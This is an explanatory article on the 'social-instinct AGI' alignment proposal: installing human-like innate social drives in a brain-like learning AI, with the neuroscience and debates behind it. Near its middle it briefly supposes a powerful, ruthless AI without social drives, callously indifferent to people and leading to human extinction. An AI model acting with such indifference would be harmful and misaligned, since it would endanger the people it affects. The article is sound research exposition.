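# Copying Human Social Instincts, Without a Whole Person, into an Artificial Learner

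## The proposal and the background it needs

Social-instinct AGI is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the motivations their designers intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do roughly everything that people and groups of people do with their minds. Researchers would first work out how the human brain produces its inborn social drives, such as compassion and the wish for approval. Programmers would then write similar drives into a brain-like learner, an AI that learns by methods close to those of the human cortex and related brain areas and starts out knowing almost nothing. Nobody has yet built such a learner or fully worked out how the drives work.

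Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has produced the most detailed version of the proposal. His basic reason, given in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), is that sufficiently human-like AIs with good motives can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that no plan will help if people can't. Since some people turn out kind and honest, Byrnes wants to know what makes them so.

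Whole-brain emulation is one of two other routes to human-like motives that usually come up alongside this one. It would scan one person's brain in enough detail for a computer simulation to think and act as that person would. The emulation would start with that person's character, memories, loyalties and grudges. A brain-like learner would start with none of these and would have to develop a character from its drives and experiences. Its builders wouldn't need to scan anyone's brain, but they would have to understand the drives, which an emulation project might copy without understanding.

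Developers already use the other route, which is to train large language models to predict human text. The models pick up human ways of talking and many human norms in the process. Byrnes wants to copy human drives themselves rather than the writing they lead people to produce. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from January 2026, he attributes chatbots' more or less common-sense way of following instructions to this kind of imitation. He also thinks the benefit is inseparable from a limit on what such models can work out beyond what people already know, so he does not expect imitation to help with a brain-like learner.

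It is also unclear whether the motives have to be human-like at all. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an AI's ethical restraints need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, whatever concepts or drives lie behind them. If that is right, copying human drives is one option among many. Its particular appeal is that humans are a working, if unreliable, example, while there is no known comparable example of a powerful mind that others designed to pursue a chosen goal.

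### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries actions, gets a numerical score called reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The reward function is the rule that sets the score. For a chess program, it can be a few lines of code that give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a version of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that no one has yet invented in software.

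Suppose a student who has just moved to a new town is hungry, wanders into a bakery and eats a warm roll. Circuits she was born with respond to food in an empty stomach, and that response is the reward. Over the next few weeks she builds a world model, learning that the bakery is across the bridge, the rolls come out at eight and the shop shuts at two. The critic learns to estimate how much reward a situation or plan will bring, so even the thought of the bakery becomes attractive. The actor, or planner, proposes plans such as crossing the bridge now or staying in bed. The world model predicts their likely consequences and the critic scores them. Going to the bakery scores higher, so she gets up.

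The critic improves by comparing its estimates with what happens next. In the standard textbook form, the error at each step is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at that step, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic's estimate at the bakery door is 4, and the roll then brings a reward of 10, with no rewards after it. The error is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. If the critic corrects a tenth of its error each time, the door's estimate rises to 4.6, and after many visits it approaches 10. The bridge brings no reward itself, but because it leads to the door, its estimate climbs towards 9 if γ is 0.9. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel these errors, which is one reason to take the comparison between brains and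 such programs seriously.

An innate drive is a circuit, specified by the genes, that produces reward or punishment under certain conditions, so it belongs in r. The student was born with a circuit that makes eating pleasant when she is hungry, and she learned to want to cross that bridge. If she also has an inborn circuit that makes it pleasant to see a friend pleased, she may one morning buy a second roll for Anna. Explicit plans such as "get Anna breakfast" come from a long interaction between her drives and what she has learned, and Byrnes warns against expecting each drive to match an English word such as "altruism".

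A brain-like learner would have a slot in its source code for the reward function, and programmers could put anything they liked there. Byrnes thinks this choice is by far the most important opportunity to influence what the system ends up wanting. Leaving the slot empty would not work. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero. From this and other considerations, he concludes that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the inborn reward function. The MuZero example supports only the weaker claim that a learner of this type needs some reward. A concern for justice might still grow out of fairly general drives, without a specifically social one behind it.

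### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, a post from February 2022 revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On his account, these regions learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds mostly innate circuitry, including the brain's reward function.

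Some of that circuitry acts without learning. Cold causes goosebumps, for example, and in mice, a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead apparently connects directly to one for running away. The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes argues that this explains how two broadly similar learning systems can produce such different animals. In his deliberately simplified version, a human brainstem rewards high social status, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess with one reward function and Go with another.

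This division is a contested hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold that the cortex has specialised machinery of its own from the start. If they are right, the social drives may not form a separate part that an engineer could copy without the rest.

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem by whether intelligence depends on them. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably necessary, at least early in training, but compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness are not. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well, who understand the world and use language perfectly well while seeming to lack some of the usual social instincts. A third group includes anything else a programmer might think up, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. If he is right, a team that left out the social drives could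 still get a very capable system, which Byrnes expects would be callously indifferent to people. Leaving them out is also less work, since no one knows how to write them.

### How the idea developed

Byrnes sketched the proposal in 2021, in a survey of ways to keep AGI under control. He wanted an AI whose moral intuitions would stay human-like in strange situations that no training example covers. He thought the most promising way to get this was to install the algorithms that produce those intuitions in people, with jealousy and the like turned off. He leaned optimistic but wasn't very confident. One worry was that researchers might have no way to check the algorithms until they had an AGI to run them on.

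In the 2022 series, Byrnes named the idea "social-instinct AGI" and contrasted it with "controlled AGI". In controlled AGI, the designers decide what the system should try to do, such as invent a better solar cell or carry out its supervisor's wishes, and build it to want that. Designers of a social-instinct AGI would leave its particular goals open. Their confidence in it would rest on knowing the process that formed those goals, because related drives lead people to behave well some of the time. Byrnes recommended work on both approaches. No one knew whether either was feasible, and a project could combine them, for instance by using methods from controlled AGI to debug a social-instinct system.

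He also said that drives are only half of the recipe and that life experience is the other half. Raising an AI in a loving family will not make it kind if nothing in it responds to love. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and the stories often end with serious injuries. David Jilk and colleagues had already combined the two in 2017, when they proposed reverse-engineering human social instincts, installing them in an AI, and only then raising it among people.

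Byrnes proposed a brain circuit for the drives in 2024 and published posts on its everyday consequences in 2025. When he revised the series in January 2026, he added "reward function design" to his list of research programmes that deserve more people. In the announcement of the revision, he complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared much more about how to maximise a reward function than about what it should be, and that the field therefore lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work.

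In the 2026 notes, Byrnes turns from the neuroscience to its use and says that developers should not be "slavishly copying human social instincts into AGIs". These drives have always operated in a human body and culture, at human speed, and may produce different conduct elsewhere. He would also rather not have an AGI with bloodlust or teenage angst. He therefore keeps two drives. *Sympathy reward* is the pleasure or displeasure a person gets from thinking that someone they like feels good or bad. *Approval reward* is the same response when the other person's feelings are about oneself. He thinks programmers can and should omit the hostile counterparts, which make an enemy's suffering pleasant and picking a fight attractive. He says much of this is new even to him and greatly needs scrutiny.

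### Neighbouring ideas

Marblestone came to the subject from neuroscience. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had equipped the brain with many highly specific cost functions, which act as training signals, and that each might train a different part of the cortex. He wanted to explain how brains learn what their species needs to know, and social drives were only part of his answer. He now endorses Byrnes's framework and suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He writes that the proposed mechanisms are not fully worked out, either biologically or as algorithms, and that refining them would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

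He also reports a suggestion from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Hinton has become more optimistic about alignment because of the maternal instinct in mammals, which lets a baby strongly control the behaviour of a mother far more intelligent and powerful than itself. Hinton's idea is narrower than Byrnes's because it draws on a single relationship, but that relationship has the right imbalance of power, whereas sympathy and the wish for approval mostly operate among rough equals. Marblestone calls the suggestion "wacky-sounding" and thinks research on steering circuits could develop it.

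Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, said in response to Byrnes's 2021 sketch that human-like social instincts had the best odds of success among the approaches it listed. He counted his own aim, an AGI centred on compassion and unconditional love, as an example of this approach. But compassion in that sense is a rich human concept, and Byrnes starts with lower-level circuits that contain no such concept. Goertzel added that a compassionate AGI would still need a fair amount of corrigibility, meaning openness to correction, and that much of this depends on the system's design, whatever its main motivation.

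Kaj Sotala, who wrote an older survey of safety proposals, including human-like architectures, with Roman Yampolskiy, has since suggested that developers may not have to build in all of the social instincts themselves. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people get along by constantly simulating one another, and that these simulations probably already include a weak motivation to do what others would like. An AI that got better at modelling people would then also tend to become more considerate. Byrnes doesn't expect this to happen, and people who read others well and exploit them are difficult for the hypothesis to explain.

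*Endogenous alignment*, a 2026 post, starts from the idea that parents can teach a toddler to say "please" and not to hit because the child already has instincts that make the teaching work. It cites Byrnes's notes as the kind of research the field needs more of.

### Whether anyone will build such a learner

This matters for AI only if someone builds a brain-like learner, or something close to it. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, which are trained first on an enormous amount of human text and then further by reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects a different kind of system to overtake them. In January 2026 he guessed this would take 5 to 25 years, but allowed that it could take more or less time. He argued that language models were far from being able to, for example, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with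 no human help.

Language models have improved a great deal since then. In June, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau", which he had once used to describe their prospects. He instead compared them to chess engines, saying they may keep improving at some things for years while staying bad at others that matter more. He has not published a full argument for that view and does not plan to, so readers have little basis for evaluating it. Others share his doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has promoted loosely brain-inspired designs for decades. LeCun's current design compresses what it observes into an abstract state and discards needless detail, whereas a language model predicts each successive word. Some of Byrnes's colleagues at Astera are also trying to build brain-like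 AI.

Marblestone concedes that Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough. Byrnes is not enthusiastic about brain-like AI. He compares his job to earthquake safety, where people prepare for something they would rather not see happen. In the scenario in the 2026 notes, one group already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like learner, others are between a few months and two years behind, efforts to halt AI development have failed, and whole-brain emulation did not arrive in time. Byrnes thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he offers the social drives as the least bad thing he can think of to put in such a learner.

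## Can innate drives be separated from what the brain learns?

The student who buys a second roll for Anna may have inherited a circuit that makes a friend's pleasure pleasant, but she learned the rest, including who Anna is, what Anna likes for breakfast and where the bakery is. To copy her social drives into a machine, an engineer would have to extract the circuit without this knowledge. The circuit would then have to work with the knowledge of a learner that has a different body and upbringing. The separability premise is that both are possible, and the proposal fails if it is false.

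The premise requires only that someone could write down the innate part by itself, as one can write "eating is pleasant when the stomach is empty" without listing the foods a person has come to like. This may be possible even though drives and knowledge clearly don't work independently.

The case for copying innate drives separately from what the brain learns could be wrong in two ways. The cortex might have built-in social knowledge that the drives rely on, which a copy of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would lack. Or people might learn most of their social motives from experience and from one another, in which case the innate part might be too small to be worth copying.

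### Rewired and missing cortex

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk connects Byrnes's division to an older idea, cortical uniformity. On this view, the cortex has a fairly simple and consistent structure, and most of its abilities are learned. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested a version of this idea in ferrets. Soon after the animals were born, the group rerouted fibres from their eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. In 2000 the group reported that this cortex had developed cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, though in a less orderly map. The ferrets also responded to light arriving by this route as a visual stimulus. Input evidently determines much of what a patch of cortex becomes, at least in the senses.

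Researchers have also studied the drives in animals missing most of their cortex. In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton removed the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, from newborn hamsters. The hamsters still developed the usual behaviour of their species, including play and care of pups. When the researchers also destroyed evolutionarily older cortex along the midline, play did not develop and maternal care suffered. The nearest human case is hydranencephaly, in which a child is born without most of the cerebral hemispheres. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who spent time with several such children, reported in a 2007 review that they smile and laugh, fuss when something displeases them, and respond differently to familiar people and strangers.

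A fair amount of social behaviour therefore needs little or no neocortex. But the hamsters complicate the division between innate drives and learning, because two of their most social behaviours depended on the older cortex, which Byrnes also assigns to learning. Removing it might have destroyed an innate circuit, or only learned signals that an innate circuit elsewhere needs. Smiling and play-fighting are also very different from guilt, and nobody has shown that anything like guilt survives such a loss.

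### What the cell-type atlases show

In December 2023, several teams published atlases of the cell types in the whole mouse brain. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured which genes were active in about 7 million single cells and kept the 4 million or so that gave good data. Software then sorted the cells into clusters with similar gene activity, treating two clusters as different only if at least eight genes clearly distinguished them. This produced 5,322 clusters, 98 per cent of them neuronal. The main groups of neurons, which overlap a little, had these counts:

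| Neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the epithalamus | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

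The cortex in this broad sense has 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major structure, so its count is low for its size. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, used a different method on about 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 clusters. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem.

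Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. A learning region can reuse the same few kinds of cell because experience determines what each copy does. An innate rule has to work before any experience, so the genome must specify the parts and how they connect, and it can do so by giving them distinct cell types. Their example is swallowing, in which a circuit in the medulla fires dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping track of breathing and of what is in the mouth and stomach. Hundreds of routines like this, each with its own cells, would add up to a great many types. The retina is a precedent, since a single cell type there often does one specific computation.

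They express the difference as a scaling law. If a region has N neurons and T cell types, then T grows roughly as

T ∝ Nᵏ

with k below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. To take two made-up values, ten times as many neurons would bring about 1.6 times as many types if k were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2. On this account, the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only 6 million years because evolution just had to make more of the same cells.

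Chen and Macosko also assign compassion and social bonding to the steering subsystem, but the atlases cannot support that claim, because a count of cell types does not show what any circuit computes. Many of the brainstem's clusters may serve breathing, posture and digestion, and nobody knows how many are involved in dealing with other animals. A short list of cell types also does not prove that the cortex starts out empty, because two patches of cortex could contain identical types and still differ from birth in how those cells connect.

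The number of clusters may also overstate the number of separate rules. Chen and Macosko describe the steering regions' cell types as highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another closely, while the cortex has fewer types that differ more. They warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. They also suspect that the old survival circuits have changed little during evolution, whereas Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new types to them. Mice are a good guide to human drives if these circuits have barely changed, but if evolution has kept adding to them, the drives that make people unusual may have no counterpart in a mouse.

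Some of the diversity may come from experience. Hongkui Zeng's group found that cell types in the mouse visual cortex keep diversifying after birth, according to The Scientist's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*. The NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* reports that new types appear especially around events such as the first opening of the eyes. Langlieb and colleagues say they need more data, from animals facing different challenges, to learn which of their clusters are fixed by development and which can change in adulthood. In the steering regions, most of the diversity probably comes from development. The genes that best separate the clusters encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off as the brain forms. *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans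 of the cerebrum* (2026) links combinations of these proteins to families of neurons in the fruit fly, including neurons that control mating.

The atlases also don't put the border quite where Byrnes does. He counts the amygdala as a learning region, but part of it groups with the hypothalamus in Yao and colleagues' data. In *Integrative Single-Cell Epigenomic Atlas Annotates the Regulatory Genome of the Adult Mouse Brain*, the amygdala is one of the three regions with the most cell types of their own. The pallidum, which Chen and Macosko count as steering, is among the less diverse regions in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*.

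I would not treat Chen and Macosko's paper as a second opinion on Byrnes, either.

They credit him with the idea of the subsystems, and both of them worked on Langlieb and colleagues' atlas. The stronger evidence in their paper comes from experiments that interfere with the circuits. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of steering cells can cause thirst, itch or something like the experience of social isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused sudden despair or shame. But the current also affects whatever the stimulated spot connects to, including the cortex, so a patient's shame may still depend on what they have learned over a lifetime to consider shameful.

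### Social knowledge built into the cortex

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that natural selection gave people many specialised reasoning systems, including one for detecting cheats. Their best-known evidence is a logic puzzle in which people must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is abstract, but most succeed when breaking it means taking a benefit without meeting the condition for it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a related argument that infants have *core knowledge*, a small set of inborn systems for representing objects, numbers, places, agents and social partners. Her claim is more about what infants understand than what they want, and it doesn't depend on these systems being in the cortex.

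Adults' skill at the card puzzle doesn't show whether the skill is innate, since everyone has had years of practice with cheats. Research on faces comes closer to separating the innate from the learned. Adult monkeys normally have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces, by people wearing welders' masks, had patches for hands but not for faces. But in 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that people blind from birth show a face response in the usual part of the cortex when they feel 3D-printed faces. One possible explanation for both results is that inherited long-range connections favour a certain location for face responses, which then develop through experience.

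If the cortex inherits only wiring that makes social concepts easy to learn, the engineer must copy some of that wiring as well as the drives. Copying would be harder if a strong version of evolved modularity is true and social motives depend on concepts that the cortex has from the start. The engineer would then have to rebuild those concepts too, and there may be no clear limit to what must be copied.

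### Basic emotions or constructed ones

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals for decades, described seven inherited emotional systems that an engineer might try to copy. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), he traced them largely to the brainstem, hypothalamus and nearby regions. Care for the young, distress at separation and play are the most obviously social. Electrical stimulation in the right place can trigger a coordinated pattern of behavior, such as an attack or a series of separation calls. Animals will also work to turn some of this stimulation on and some of it off, which suggests that the circuits produce reward and punishment as well as movements.

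In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions such as anger and guilt are not innate. In her account, the brain starts with ways of regulating the body and with feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up. It makes anger or guilt by interpreting those feelings with concepts learned from other people. Barrett, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies in 2012 and found little sign that any region responds consistently and specifically to one emotion. If Barrett is right, guilt has no circuit of its own to copy. A machine could inherit good and bad feelings and bodily alertness, but it would have to learn guilt by growing up among people who have the concept.

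The imaging result doesn't rule out Panksepp's systems. A scanner averages over many thousands of neurons, and the atlases show small groups of different cells packed together in the hypothalamus, so two circuits with opposite effects could look the same in a scan. Panksepp's evidence is also limited, since we can learn little about human guilt from a rat that attacks when its brain is stimulated.

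Byrnes's argument needs a weaker claim than Panksepp's. He doesn't expect drives to line up with everyday words, so he could accept much of what Barrett says about guilt. But he can't accept that nothing specifically social underlies guilt.

### Drives that change with experience

The steering subsystem is not completely fixed. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and dominance can change how strongly its drives compete. They compare this to updating the variables in a program whose code stays the same. In a 2020 study they cite, Stefanos Stagkourakis, David Anderson and colleagues examined male mice that became more aggressive after winning a series of fights. Winning strengthened connections onto a group of cells in the hypothalamus. When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened those connections, the effect of winning grew or shrank.

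This doesn't refute the premise, but it makes the copying harder. A snapshot of an adult's circuits would contain both inherited rules and settings that came from that adult's history. An engineer would need to tell them apart, and would also have to copy the rules that update the settings or replace those rules with others.

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that experience can add new ends, things an individual wants for their own sake. His central evidence is a 2005 experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats nevertheless pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They apparently wanted the cue itself, since they no longer had much reason to want the sugar.

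An older experiment by Robert Rescorla added another step. Rats learned that a cue predicted food and then, with no food present, that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the cue but still responded to the tone. The further a signal was from the original reward, the less its value depended on that reward.

Byrnes's framework can accommodate these results. In the equation from the previous section, the critic set a high estimate V for the cue while sugar was still good, and no later visit to the cue had corrected it. The inborn reward, r, has not changed. On that reading, the estimate should fade as the cue is repeated without reward. If it starts at 5 and the critic corrects a tenth of its error each time, it falls to about 0.6 after twenty presentations. Rigoli agrees that acquired rewards usually stop motivating behaviour when nothing reinforces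 them. But he points to evidence that people form their ethical values mostly in childhood and adolescence and then largely keep them, which is hard to reconcile with steady fading unless something, such as other people's approval, keeps reinforcing those values.

Part of this disagreement is over words. Rigoli uses "reward function" for whatever values a planner gives to outcomes, and Byrnes uses it for the inborn source of reward. Rigoli does not deny that there are inborn social motives. He notes that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and joint attention and help others without prompting. His argument therefore still allows inborn drives to be separated from what is learned, but it gives them less influence over a person's ultimate values. He imagines someone who wins approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to parents,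 and who eventually values tradition itself. He calls this explanation speculative. If it is right, two AIs with identical drives could end up with different ultimate values because their teachers approved of different things.

He also proposes *imitative incentive learning*, in which people adopt the goals they see others pursue. In Albert Bandura's 1961 experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves, though nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli suggests that the children may have inferred that damaging the doll was worth doing and adopted that goal. If people have this tendency, designers of an artificial learner could copy it too, or deliberately leave it out.

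### Social skills as cultural inventions

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people inherit much less social machinery than most of her colleagues suppose. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people learn from others how to imitate and how to work out what someone is thinking, much as they learn to read. In her view, genes supply a "starter kit" of powerful general learning, attention to faces and voices, and a temperament that makes people tolerant of company and responsive to social rewards.

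In a 2007 experiment, Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Cecilia Heyes had volunteers move their little finger when they saw someone move an index finger, and vice versa. Before this training, watching a finger move primed the muscle for the same finger, but afterwards it primed the muscle for the other one. If brief practice can reverse this apparently automatic copying, practice might also have created it, although the experiment doesn't show that it did.

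If Heyes is right, more of human social ability has to be taught and less of it can be copied. Her view is still fairly compatible with Byrnes's, because her starter kit includes a liking for social rewards, the sort of drive he wants to install. But a machine that had this liking and no one to teach it about minds might want to please people without being able to tell whether it had pleased them.

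### Observations that would tell these views apart

Transplants come closest to testing the premise directly. In 2001 Kevin Long, Grace Kennedy and Evan Balaban reported moving tissue from the developing brains of quail into chick embryos.

Chicks normally approach the maternal call of their own species, but some with quail tissue transplanted in and around the midbrain preferred the quail call. The transplant had carried an inborn social preference into another species' brain. But a call is a simple sound that an infant animal can recognise without knowing anything else. A similar result for a preference that depends on learning, such as attachment to one particular companion, would support the premise much more. Larry Young's laboratory came some way towards this in 2004. Male meadow voles don't normally form pairs, but when the researchers increased the amount of one hormone receptor in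 the voles' ventral pallidum, the animals began to prefer a familiar partner.

Comparing animals raised alone with animals raised in groups would help separate inherited circuits from the effects of experience. If the social cell groups of the hypothalamus have the same types and connections in both, and differ only in how strongly they respond, that would support Chen and Macosko's picture of fixed code with changing variables. If the connections fail to form in isolated animals, there is less of an inherited rule to copy. The same comparison in the cortex would help test evolved modularity, which predicts that some socially specialised responses appear before the animal could have learned them.

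Barrett and Panksepp differ over what people would feel when doctors stimulate the same spot in the hypothalamus. If patients from cultures with very different ideas about emotion all reported an urge to hide from other people, that would point to an inherited social drive, even if they named it differently. If some reported shame, others fear and others only a sick feeling, the circuit would seem to supply raw discomfort and the culture everything else.

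A useful test of Rigoli's argument would be to repeat Parkinson's experiment with approval instead of sugar. Children could learn to associate a symbol with praise from an adult they like, and then be given a reason to stop caring what that adult thinks. If they soon lost interest in the symbol, their inborn drives would still ultimately determine what they valued. If they kept valuing it for years without anyone's approval, copying every drive correctly would not be enough to determine what an artificial learner ends up wanting.

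## How an innate circuit can react to a thought about another person

Even if an engineer managed to separate the innate drives from everything a brain learns, the drives would still have to act on what it learns. When Jun tells the student that Xiu thinks she is cute, the student feels a rush of pleasure and alertness. Some innate circuit has reacted, though Jun may have used the same tone as for a remark about the weather. The circuit reacted to a thought, which the student had built from things that genes could not specify in advance, such as who Xiu is and what "cute" means.

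Byrnes uses this example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his 2024 article proposing a brain circuit for the drives. It illustrates the grounding problem, which is how a fixed innate circuit can respond to concepts that the brain learned later and never labelled. On his account, the cortex stores knowledge as a huge number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes can't wire pattern 387294 to a reaction because they can't specify in advance which cells will represent Xiu.

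Genes influence the general layout of the cortex, so sights and sounds mostly end up in different places, but this layout isn't precise enough to separate "Xiu thinks you're cute" from "Fang thinks you're cute". Both thoughts consist of the same kinds of data, yet a student may be thrilled by one and dismayed by the other. Learning alone doesn't explain how the brain connects each thought to the right reaction, because a learning circuit needs some signal that marks the right answer.

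In his earlier post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes admits that the problem might have no solution, which would mean he is wrong that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. The problem would be easier if social concepts were inborn, since genes could then specify both a concept and the reaction to it. Byrnes thinks the brain can manage without inborn social concepts, using four ingredients.

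### Innate detectors

The steering subsystem has its own access to the senses. Its detectors check raw sights, sounds, smells and tastes for simple features and trigger a reaction when those features are present. One detector might respond to a small, dark, skittering blob. It would mistakenly react to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that sat still.

Byrnes thinks people also have detectors for conspecifics (other members of their species) that respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. He proposes that these detectors all switch on one internal signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he refers instead to a "social attention reflex".

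He places the visual detectors in or near the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, and the sound detectors in the neighbouring inferior colliculus. He guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where many small groups of cells take part in social behaviour. He suggests finding the face detector first and then investigating everything it connects to.

Byrnes calls this ingredient "rock-solid" in his mind, because nearly all animals treat their own species differently when they mate, fight or care for young. That is a good reason to believe in the detectors, but a weaker one to believe in a single flag, since each behaviour could have its own detector and wiring.

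Newborns provide some of the best evidence for a human face detector. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues moved simple drawings past babies less than about an hour old. The babies' eyes followed a drawing of a face further than one with the same features jumbled. But in 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion found that newborns did not prefer a real face to a scrambled one when both had more features in the upper half. Newborns may just prefer top-heavy patterns. This would still fit Byrnes's view, because he expects crude detectors and a top-heavy pattern in front of a newborn is usually a face.

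Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces have had conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that such monkeys preferred pictures of faces to those of other objects. The monkeys in Arcaro and Livingstone's 2017 study looked more at hands.

It is also unclear whether the colliculus does the detecting. In 2024, Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues reported that cells in the superior colliculus of adult macaques respond more to faces than to other objects within about 40 milliseconds, before the face regions of the cortex do. When the researchers silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, the collicular cells almost stopped responding to pictures. The face preference in these adults therefore depended on the cortex, and the animals had also had years to learn about faces, so the early response doesn't establish that the colliculus has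 an innate face detector. Byrnes himself doubts some of the methods used in the papers on collicular detectors and warns against accepting those papers uncritically.

### Short-term predictors

A detector can't explain the student's reaction to Jun's news, since Xiu is not in the room. It also can't explain why people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. To explain these reactions, Byrnes needs a short-term predictor, a small learning circuit that forecasts an innate reaction a fraction of a second ahead.

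*The short-term predictor* explains the predictor with the example of a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and then gets hit in the face. After this happens a few times, the golfer flinches at the shout. The predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain. The *context* is whatever the person is perceiving or thinking, here the shout and perhaps the knowledge of being on a golf course. The *output* is the forecast, which can cause a flinch. The *supervisor* is a signal of the actual reaction, which arrives a moment later.

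Byrnes describes the learning in words. The simplest textbook rule that fits his description is

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

error = a − p

new wᵢ = wᵢ + g × η × (a − p) × xᵢ

Each x is the activity of one context signal, and each w is the strength of its connection to the predictor. The forecast is p, and the actual reaction is a. The learning rate η sets the size of each correction. The switch g is 1 when the person is paying the right kind of attention and 0 otherwise, and the connection strengths don't change when g is 0. If a spider causes a reaction of 1, the thought of a spider starts with a connection of 0, and η is 0.2, the forecast rises to 0.2 after one encounter and 0.36 after two.

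This solves part of the grounding problem. The genes only have to specify which reaction trains the predictor and where the predictor's output goes. The predictor then learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come before the reaction, wherever those patterns are, so the conspecific flag can switch on when the student merely thinks about Xiu.

Byrnes believes that the steering subsystem usually acts on the forecast unless its own circuits have better information. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* illustrates this with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns. When Burns was a teenager with a fear of heights, his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared and didn't come back. In Byrnes's reading, the predictor forecast fear, the forecast caused fear, and the fear made the forecast look correct.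 This loop could end only when a brainstem circuit, after a long time without harm, forcibly calmed him down. The forecast was then wrong, and the predictor learned from the error. Byrnes admits that this "kinda feels like speculation piled on top of speculation", but he thinks it is right.

He expects most of the relevant predictors to be in small clusters of medium spiny neurons, a cell type typical of the striatum. These clusters would be in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, with dopamine probably carrying the training signal. He is as confident in this ingredient as in the first, but much less sure of the anatomical details.

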